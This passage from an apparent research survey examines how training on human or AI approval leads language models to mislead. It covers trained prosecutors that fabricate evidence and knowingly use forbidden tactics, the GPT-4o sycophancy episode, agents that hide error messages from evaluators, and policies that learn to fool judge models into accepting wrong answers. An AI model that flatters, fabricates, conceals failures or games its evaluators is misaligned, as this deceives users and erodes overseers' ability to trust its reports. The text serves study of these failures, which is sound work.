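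The figures for false claims are more reliable than those for style. It is fairly easy to tell from a reply whether an assistant claimed a feature, but harder to tell whether the reply palters. OpenAI's o3-mini made these judgments, and Liang and colleagues compared a sample of them with the opinions of 1,200 people. Its judgments matched the human majority in 70 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the category, but the people agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance.

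The size of the effect also depended on the setting. After RLHF, the four misleading habits the researchers tracked increased by only 8 to 10 percent on a separate set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant. In the shopping scenarios, which came from the same earlier project as the trained models, paltering and unverified claims rose by more than half, and the other two habits rose by about 27 and 40 percent.

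### Rewarding belief itself

Approval is usually a judgment of an answer, but some developers now train models for negotiation and sales, where success means changing what another party thinks or does. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) tested how such training affects honesty. They used records of 1,221 criminal trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One language model acted as the prosecutor, with a fixed list of evidence, and another acted as the juror.

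The prosecutor made its case in three rounds. After each round, the juror stated its probability of convicting. The reward was the rise in that probability from start to finish, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,121 trials and tested them on the other 100.

Training made the prosecutor much better at convincing jurors. When a skeptical juror started with a 10 percent probability of conviction, the smaller model raised it by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, even though the instructions told the prosecutor to be honest. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a surveillance video from a pub, though no trial in the collection took place after 1913.

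With the skeptical juror, nearly every trial came to include false information, compared with 73 percent of trials when the juror started out neutral. If a juror demands stronger evidence but can't check it, the prosecutor has more reason to invent it.

The design made fabrication unusually effective. The researchers told the juror that the prosecutor might hold evidence back, but that whatever it revealed was "always true". In lens model terms, they told the judge to give full weight to a cue it could not check. Real jurors, buyers or business partners would be more suspicious, and some would investigate. The study shows how readily models learn in training to exploit such a weakness, but it does not measure how large the effect would be on people. Wei and colleagues name the simulated jurors as a limitation.

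The language model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as both the juror and the auditor that identified fabrications and other forbidden tactics. Doctoral students who reviewed the auditor's findings for 30 trials agreed with 95 percent of the findings. They saw the auditor's verdicts before giving their own, so this figure probably overstates how often they would have agreed independently.

Honest methods also worked. Wei and colleagues analyzed 8,800 transcripts, controlling for the trial and the setup. They found that logical argument and anchoring, which means leading with a fact that frames later ones, were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction, along with misrepresented evidence, false information and telling the juror what to believe. The reward did not distinguish between these methods, so training could favor whichever was easiest for the model to find.

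When the researchers deducted 0.3 from the reward for each forbidden tactic the auditor detected, the number of such tactics fell by more than half, and by 60 to 72 percent if the model had first practiced on honest examples from a stronger model. But with this penalty, training made the prosecutor only modestly more persuasive. Listing the forbidden tactics in the instructions, with or without practice on honest examples, reduced their use at first, but the model returned to them as training continued. It sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning that a tactic was forbidden just before using it in its argument.

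### Does the model know that the claim is false?

A model can make a false statement even though it represents the truth internally, or because it no longer represents the truth. The difference matters for remedies because developers might detect the first kind of falsehood by examining the model, while the second may leave no sign.

Liang and colleagues tried to measure it. They asked the shopping assistant directly whether the product had the feature, took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, and compared that with what it told the customer. Their index of indifference to truth is

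1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if claims always follow beliefs, or always contradict them, and 1 if the two are unrelated. After RLHF it rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the products so much as stopped reporting what it had on them. They add that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty.

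Wei and colleagues got a different result when they asked prosecutor models whether fabricated claims were accurate facts about the case. Fabrications produced later in training were easier to recognize. But models from later in training were worse at recognizing any given fabrication, and they did worst when asked in the middle of the trial. Some of the fabrications were therefore probably errors that the model itself could not identify.

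After extra training to recognize fabrications, the model identified them almost perfectly but still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. A model can have the relevant knowledge without using it in what it tells people if its reward doesn't depend on doing so.

Wen and colleagues tested a detection method on the model they had trained with RLHF. The method uses a model's internal activity, and it had almost perfectly detected bad code from a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write it whenever a trigger appeared. On the RLHF model, it did little better than guessing. This shows that success against deliberately planted deception is weak evidence that a method will catch unplanned deception. It doesn't prove that the RLHF model had no internal record of its errors, because the two models differ in many ways.

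### Feedback from users and from paid annotators

The best-known case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Lambert quotes an exchange in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

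OpenAI said that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. This update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Lambert guesses that reinforcement learning tends to improve whichever objective is easiest to improve.

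The checks before release repeated the problem in the training. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But the trial measured approval, so it couldn't show whether the model had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. No test measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

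The episode is limited evidence about truthfulness because OpenAI's account describes excessive agreement and does not report whether factual accuracy fell. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of how much each change contributed. Still, its statement that user feedback probably amplified the shift is more credible because the company had reason to prefer a less embarrassing explanation.

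Much of the disagreement over whether RLHF teaches models to mislead depends on whose feedback people mean. Fluri, Chandna and Carroll accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behavior in real products, and Carroll has co-written research on that danger. They doubt that Wen and colleagues' results show how much this happens in standard RLHF, where developers pay annotators to rate answers.

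There are good reasons to expect users and paid annotators to rate differently. Users rate answers to their own questions, and usually don't know the right answer. They may also have a personal stake in hearing that they are right. They choose when to rate, often before they can find out whether the advice was good. Paid annotators normally judge a stranger's conversation. The developer can give them instructions, sources and more time, and can dismiss those who accept everything, as Wen and colleagues did. In lens model terms, annotators have less reason to give weight to flattery and a better chance of using valid cues.

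However, annotators also tend to favor agreement with the user, even when the belief in question isn't their own. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, analyzed preference data that Anthropic had collected from human evaluators. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimizing against models of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

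Wen and colleagues used two rewards for the reading task, one based on website visitors' ratings of answers to their own prompts and the other on judgments by evaluators with instructions and unlimited time. The false positive rate rose by about 24 points with both. This isn't a fair comparison of the two groups, because neither reward model was given the story, so any extra care the instructed evaluators took could hardly have affected the training. A fair comparison would collect verdicts from users and annotators on the same answers, train one policy on each group's verdicts with the relevant sources available to the reward model, and then measure how often a third group accepts wrong answers.

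## Does the link survive new kinds of answers and new subjects?

Whoever supplies the verdicts, developers collect them on one set of answers and then rely on them for many others. The link between approval and truth can break for three reasons. First, training can change how the model writes, which can change the validity of each cue. Second, the questions can move into subjects the judge doesn't know. The judge then falls back on cues that require no knowledge of the subject, which lowers the matching index, G. Third, the judge may not be able to see some of the relevant evidence. That lowers environmental predictability, Re, and reweighting the remaining cues can't make up for it.

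### Correcting a reward on a fixed set of answers

When developers notice that a reward model favors a feature such as length, they often correct the reward. Lamparth and colleagues analyze what this correction achieves. Developers test the reward model on a set of answers called the audit distribution. Regressing the reward on features of those answers, such as length, confidence and sycophancy, gives each feature a weight. Lamparth and colleagues call these weights linear reliance. In the lens model, they correspond to cue utilization, with the reward model as the judge.

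The simplest correction subtracts the unwanted term. If the reward rises by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length, then

corrected reward = reward − 0.5 · length

Repeating the regression on the same answers now gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights as they were. This follows from the arithmetic, so a developer who tests the correction on the audit set will always find that it worked.

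The guarantee doesn't cover the policy-induced distribution, meaning the answers that a trained policy writes. Suppose a reward rises with length up to 300 words and then stays level. If the audit answers have 100 to 300 words, the regression shows the reward rising strongly with length. But if the policy writes answers of about 400 words, the original reward no longer changes with length, so the corrected reward penalizes longer answers.

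Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing a policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original. They check whether true quality changed and whether the policy now shows more or less of another spurious feature, meaning one that has no bearing on quality in the audit set.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
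|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

"Reward bias substitution" is their term for a correction that moves the problem to another feature without improving the answers. The developer estimates the size of the correction from the audit set, so the outcome can also depend on that set, for instance on whether people or language models labeled it.

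### Why audit scores can't separate the outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues prove the result mentioned earlier, that no audit score can reliably tell these outcomes apart, by holding the reward, the correction and the audit set fixed and changing only the starting model. They construct four starting models, which lead to success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Because audit scores don't depend on the starting model, every score is the same in all four cases.

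An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose that truth, length and confidence follow a joint normal distribution among a starting model's answers, all in standard units. Removing the term a · length from the reward then changes the trained policy's average of any quantity X by

−λ · a · Cov(X, length)

where λ is the optimization pressure and the covariance is over the starting model's answers. The table uses λ = 2 and a = 0.5.

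| Correlation of length with truth | Correlation of length with confidence | Change in truth | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Successful correction |
| −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Harmful bias substitution |
| +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

The correction helps if the model's long answers are mostly padding and hurts if they contain more evidence. It raises confidence if the model's short answers tend to be its confident ones. A benchmark of answers by other models gives no information about either relationship. In this example, the developer could check both by examining the starting model's own answers. Real models' answers don't follow a normal distribution, so for them this check would predict only the early part of training.

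Lamparth and colleagues also prove that comparing the two trained policies is enough to identify the outcome, provided the developer can measure true quality and tracks every spurious feature that matters. This condition is hard to meet, because a bias can still move to a feature that nobody listed. Their negative result shows that audit scores can fail in this way, but not how often they do.

### A length penalty and its side effects

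Lamparth and colleagues' main demonstration is the length-penalty experiment mentioned earlier. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with a public reward model and deducted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four runs at each level. The table compares no penalty with the largest one.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
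| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, which has open questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. The third row directly measures cue validity, on a scale where 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about correctness. As the model began to express more confidence, its confidence became a worse guide to correctness.

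Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models tend to score the resulting, more confident answers higher. This is plausible but may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. Confidence rose by only 0.04, and a model that has to be brief may also leave out steps that would have led it to the right answer. Leaving out steps would reduce accuracy less on multiple-choice questions, which need only a letter. Under either explanation, the outcome counts as harmful substitution, since quality fell while another feature rose.

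Correcting for one feature doesn't necessarily push a model toward another feature linked to it. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. In this experiment, a length penalty had no clear effect on how often the model gave in to users, although favoring shorter answers could have increased sycophancy.

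Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published method that adjusts rewards for length, using five reward models. On general instructions, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length, pooled across prompts, from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favored shorter answers. On math word problems, all five favored longer ones, and the adjustment made picking the best of several answers 3.6 points less accurate with one model. The pooled correlation was misleading because a policy can choose only among answers to the prompt it is given.

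None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough to establish that a correction had succeeded. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the decline appeared only in the retests, which covered an earlier method by some of the same researchers. Another twelve found improvements in policies' answers but didn't report what happened to the other features. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the effect on a policy's quality. Many of the corrections may well have worked despite the incomplete reporting.

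### Explanations for people who can't check the answer

A judge can become less reliable even when the policy doesn't change, because the same kind of answer may concern a subject the judge doesn't know. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set up this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high school graduates AI answers to problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

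There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the reasoning the model had generated before answering, a summary of that reasoning, an argument another model wrote afterwards in support of the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
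| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided arguments improve their judgment. Their own figures only partly support this. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw no reasoning or arguments, and no more wrong ones. They told right answers from wrong ones as well as the group that saw two-sided arguments did, and differed mainly in accepting answers more readily.

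Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, or more because each person made several judgments. The 7-point drop in wrong answers accepted with two-sided arguments could therefore be due to chance. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with full reasoning is harder to explain by chance.

The stronger evidence for misplaced trust comes from asking participants whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time, and 56 percent of their verdicts were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted the answer 36 percent of the time, and 67 percent of their verdicts were correct. Feeling that they understood thus had a large effect on participants' verdicts, but it was a poor guide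 to both the truth and the model's reasoning. Participants most often found the one-sided arguments helpful (83 percent of the time), although a different model had written them after the fact. They found the actual reasoning helpful only 57 percent of the time.

Even so, all five groups accepted right answers more often than wrong ones. If the same held among different answers to one problem, the covariance condition implies that training on these verdicts would at first raise accuracy. But a 6-point difference would be a weak signal, and a policy could gain more approval by learning to make people feel they understood.

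### Experts and non-experts

An expert can compare an explanation with what they already know. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same 90 answers that ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave to medical questions from Reddit. The physicians distinguished clearly between the models and rated ChatGPT's answers the most accurate and complete. The lay people rated all three models about equally well.

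Physicians and lay people also seemed to respond to different qualities. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand, so judging accuracy by ease of reading would have put some of these answers in the wrong order. But lay people's trust in Gemini's answers rose with physicians' accuracy ratings.

The comparison is imperfect because the groups answered different questions. Physicians rated accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while lay people rated trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. Physicians also almost never flagged an invented fact, so lay people had little to detect.

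The problem is clearer when the answers are worse. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants rated AI answers that physicians had sorted by accuracy, along with doctors' answers from an online platform. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers but rated the accurate ones higher, so their ratings probably carried some information about accuracy. *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) found no significant difference between participants' ratings of answers that experts had called perfect and their ratings of the rest, but with only 22 perfect answers, the study could easily have missed a small difference.

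People can also agree on which answer is better without agreeing on which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert read 70 pairs of answers to questions about medication, with one answer in each pair by a physician and the other by ChatGPT. They preferred the physician's answer almost every time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.94 on which answer was better but only 0.49 on which answers contained false information. The beginner found errors in 46 percent of ChatGPT's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33 percent and the expert in 56 percent. With only one person at each level, these differences may have little to do with experience. Training a reward model on such preferences would give it a very consistent signal about which answer is better but a much less reliable one about whether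 it contains errors.

Crowdworkers can agree with experts less than a language model does. According to *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), crowdworkers' most common score for summaries was 4 on coherence, relevance, fluency and consistency alike. Their agreement with experts on consistency was −0.35, worse than chance, compared with 0.65 for the language model Gemma 3. Fluency was an exception, because the language models' agreement with experts was also negative. The models' internal states contained better information about fluency than their scores did, much as Laubrock found when testing models on recognizing AI-written text.

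In specialized subjects, a language model may still judge more like a well-read outsider than a specialist. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers rated AI-written scientific reports in their own specialty or a neighboring field. Those with deeper knowledge had more specific expectations about how much support a claim needed, and the AI judge's verdicts were closer to those of researchers rating reports in a neighboring field.

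### When wrong advice comes with an explanation

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how explanations affect people's own decisions. They asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, and gave them advice from an AI system that was right about ten of every twelve images. Some participants saw only the system's prediction and its confidence, while others also read an explanation by a language model. The table shows how the advice changed their accuracy.

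| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction with explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The explanations made people follow the system more closely in both cases, which helped or hurt them depending on how often the system was right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, people would do better with explanations than with bare predictions as long as the system was right more than about 58 percent of the time. Below about 61 percent, they would do worse with explained advice than with no advice. The lay participants could therefore benefit from explanations on familiar cases and be harmed by them on unusual ones without changing how they judged.

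The explanations rarely described features that weren't there. More often they applied vague criteria, such as irregular borders, to ambiguous images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. A vague explanation fits more images, so its mistakes are harder for a reader to spot.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians and found that wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. The lead author interprets this, in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, to mean that experts test an explanation against their knowledge, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

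That is probably true, but the physicians' steady accuracy is weaker support than it seems. They had the much harder task of naming the disease without a list of options, and their first diagnosis was correct only 11.5 percent of the time without help. Wrong advice can't lower accuracy much when it is already so low. Comparing the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task avoids the difference in difficulty. The share of participants who were right only when the AI was right was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But this measure also counts people who ignored the AI and didn't know the answer, so it may partly reflect knowledge rather than deference.

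These studies don't report the full lens model equation, so we can't tell from them exactly where expertise helps. If we count an error in an explanation as an available cue because everyone can see it on the page, Re is the same for experts and laypeople, but laypeople have a lower G because they give ease and vagueness the weight that the error should have. If we count only the cues that a person can recognize, laypeople have a lower Re instead. The choice matters for remedies because a warning about vague explanations could improve the weights but wouldn't enable a layperson to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

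### Judging an agent from what it shows

Even experts can judge only what they see. ChatGPT may read web pages that its user never opens, and an agent that runs software can produce thousands of lines of output. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes RLHF when the policy has access to everything but the evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator forms a belief about what probably happened and compares outcomes by their expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF then maximizes this apparent value rather than the true value.

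For any single outcome, the evaluator may overestimate or underestimate the value. Averaged over a policy's outcomes,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation.** The policy causes more overestimation and has a higher apparent value.
- **Overjustification.** The policy causes less underestimation but has a lower true value.

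In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained deceptive inflation and overjustification to Filan using the example of a child who has to clean the house. Deceptive inflation is like the child sweeping dirt under the couch, and overjustification is like the child taking a longer route through the living room so that the parents see the broom. Neither definition requires intention, since a policy can arrive at either behavior by trial and error.

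The main theorem is that RLHF produces at least one of these failures if the policy with the highest apparent value isn't truly the best and the truly best policy doesn't have the highest apparent value. This follows from the equation. The RLHF policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger. It must therefore cause more overestimation or less underestimation, and either one meets the remaining condition for one of the failures. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator and that training has unlimited comparisons.

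Lang and colleagues illustrate the failures with an agent that installs software while the evaluator reads its log. The values here are invented. A successful installation is worth 10, a failed one −6, and skipping the installation 0. Half of all attempts succeed. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the value of a failure to −9 because nobody knows what to fix.

If the log is empty, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent skipped the installation or hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator assigns a probability of one third to a hidden failure, so an empty log seems worth −3. The last column is for a more suspicious evaluator, who assigns a hidden failure 90 percent.

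| Choice | True value | Apparent value, suspicion one third | Apparent value, suspicion 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | −3 | −8.1 |
| Install and show errors | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.95 |

Training on the first evaluator's verdicts teaches the agent to hide errors. The evaluator assumes that one in three empty logs conceals a failure, which is exactly right if the starting model makes each choice equally often. In that case, its verdicts correlate 0.91 with the true values. The correlation is below 1 only because skipped installations and hidden failures look the same, which is how missing evidence lowers Re. After training, every empty log conceals a failure, but the evaluator still assumes that only one in three does. The hidden evidence and the change in the policy's behavior together produce a larger error than the starting correlation would suggest.

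Greater suspicion solves the problem in this case, but not in general. In a second scenario, a successful installation logs no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which clutters the log and lowers the value of a success from 10 to 9. Errors always appear, so an empty log means that either the installation succeeded or the agent skipped it.

| Choice | True value | Apparent value, trust 90% | Apparent value, trust 10% |
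|---|---|---|---|
| Skip | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Install with normal log | 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Install with detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Trust is the probability the evaluator assigns to a silent success. The agent learns to do nothing when trust is high and to clutter the log (overjustification) when trust is low. No level of trust leads it to the best choice, a normal installation, because that sometimes shows an error and so always looks worse than skipping the installation.

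Overjustification resembles the costly signals in Spence's model of education, except that, as Emmons points out, the burden falls on the person receiving the signal. That burden may be worthwhile, since a detailed log subtracts half a point in this example but lets the evaluator see what happened.

Lang and colleagues also consider building the evaluator's beliefs into training, but in the first scenario even a perfect account of those beliefs may not be enough to determine the true values. Their analysis also leaves out agents that tell people how a task went, which assistants do constantly. In Liang and colleagues' shopping scenarios, the customer's only evidence about a product's features was the assistant's reply.

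## Does a stronger judge withstand a model trained against it?

A judge makes more mistakes in an unfamiliar subject, even though the answers there haven't been selected to cause them. Training a model against the judge does select for answers that cause mistakes. Developers can make a language-model judge larger or let it reason for longer. Whether that helps depends partly on how often the judge errs, but also on how easily the model being trained can find the errors.

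### How a rare error becomes a common answer

Suppose a judge rejects every wrong answer except those with one particular flaw, and that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's answers has this flaw. If the model gets a question right half the time, strong optimization removes everything the judge rejects and leaves 500 right answers for every flawed one. If the model gets the question right once in 1,000 tries, half of its answers end up flawed, and if it never gets the question right, all of them do. Testing the judge on the starting model's answers would show an error rate of 0.2 percent or less in all three cases.

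Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, observed a similar pattern in a small model. They trained it on math problems against seven model judges and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. For each kind, they multiplied how often the small model produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the small model exploited the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of those runs. The small model exploited judges only on hard problems. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer relative to others for the same problem, so an accepted trick scores highest when the other attempts fail.

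A more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge classified 98 percent of the policy's answers correctly, compared with 93 percent for the model it was built from. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one. But the policy almost never produced the worthless answers needed for these exploits on its own (19 times in about 175,000 answers), so Lyu and colleagues had to plant them in its earlier training data. Without planting, the policy exploited nothing in 300 steps, so a weakness in the judge can stay harmless if the policy never finds it.

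Random mistakes are less dangerous than systematic ones because no policy can learn to trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. In one, reversing the reward on a random 40 percent of questions lowered final accuracy only from 76 to 72 percent. In another, a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word drove accuracy from 86 percent to below 1 percent.

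Random errors still reduce performance somewhat. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a peak test score of 0.892 when the checker misjudged 5 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones, and 0.869 when it misjudged 30 percent of each. At 50 percent, where the verdicts are effectively random, the peak was still 0.781. Raising the error rate from 5 to 30 percent therefore removed about a fifth of the improvement over random verdicts.

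### Training against judges of different sizes

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the task was to solve grade-school arithmetic word problems from GSM8K. After brief fine-tuning on worked solutions, the policies solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO for at least 150 steps, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer, and had to output an immediate "yes" or "no" on whether the final answer was right. The reward depended on how strongly the judge favored "yes".

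The table shows results for the smaller policy. Ranking ability is the chance that, before training, the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one. For the last column, Wang set each judge's cutoff to accept 80 percent of right answers at the start of training, and measured how many wrong answers passed then and in steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Ranking ability | Policy's accuracy, start and step 150 | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Wrong answers accepted, start and late |
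|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 45% → 91% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |

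With the larger policy, the strongest judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted 54 percent of wrong answers late in training, up from 16 to 22 percent at the start. The other four judges accepted 78 to 99 percent. The strongest judge therefore limited the damage, and accuracy held steady under it. The wrong answers it accepted were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. One correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

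The lack of progress could have causes other than the judge. When Wang rewarded correct answers directly, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 5 points, but the smaller one's rose by only 2, which could be chance. Accuracy on the answers generated during training did rise early in 11 of the 12 combinations. In the four of these that Wang checked, the rise came mostly because random sampling more often produced the policy's most probable answer, which was no more accurate than before. A developer who tracked only the training answers could mistake this rise for a gain in ability.

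Wang also asked whether the pace of hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and policy. Two planned comparisons went against the idea that a larger gap protects the judge. With a 0.5B policy and a 3B judge, the judge's false positive rate took about 26 steps to get halfway from its starting value to 100 percent. With a 1.5B policy and a 7B judge, where the gap was smaller, it took 90. In the other comparison, the pair with the larger gap reached the halfway point in 19 steps and the other pair in 37.

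Across all 12 combinations, neither explanation reliably predicted the pace. Judges with better ranking ability did tend to be fooled less thoroughly in the end, with a correlation of −0.69. Size alone predicted this poorly, since judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47 and 89 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the experiment can't show what happens when the policy is clearly more capable than its judge.

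Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), come closer to that situation with much larger models. They trained a policy in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as the judge. The policy started slightly below the judge's accuracy of 67 percent and soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. A policy rewarded directly for correct answers peaked at 77.3 percent. Training against the judge thus improved accuracy for a while, which it hardly did in Wang's experiment. A weaker judge led to faster hacking, but weakening a judge also changes the gap, so this result fits both explanations of the pace of hacking.

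### Wrong answers that fool several judges

If judges had different weaknesses, a second judge could catch what the first one missed. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts. The task was again GSM8K, but the answer format suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent. Training raised the share of answers the model accepted from 72 to 94 percent without improving accuracy. Zhou then showed the answers to other judges.

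| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| First three judges, if all agree | 44% | 55% |

The last row shows the most favorable of three runs; the three averaged 65 percent after training. Training against the panel itself taught the policy to satisfy all three judges at once, and the panel accepted 73 percent of its wrong answers, up from 41 percent. The share accepted by the 14B model, which was not used in that training, rose from 56 to 85 percent.

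When Zhou instructed the 4B model to recompute the answer, it still accepted 72 percent of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before assessing the one it was shown, it accepted only 1.2 percent. In the terms of the lens model, it had been giving too little weight to a highly valid cue, its own solution. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem. The 4B model solved 93 percent of the problems in this test. On programming problems, committing to an answer first made a 1.7B judge slightly worse because its own solutions were mostly wrong.

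Wrong answers that fool one judge don't always work as well on another. In Wang's experiment, those that fooled the weakest Qwen judge had little extra effect on a Llama judge, while those that fooled the stronger Qwen judges had some. A policy that makes few errors also has fewer chances to fool the judge. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, it was right 84 percent of the time, and after training the judge overestimated its accuracy by only 9 points.

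### Judges that reason first

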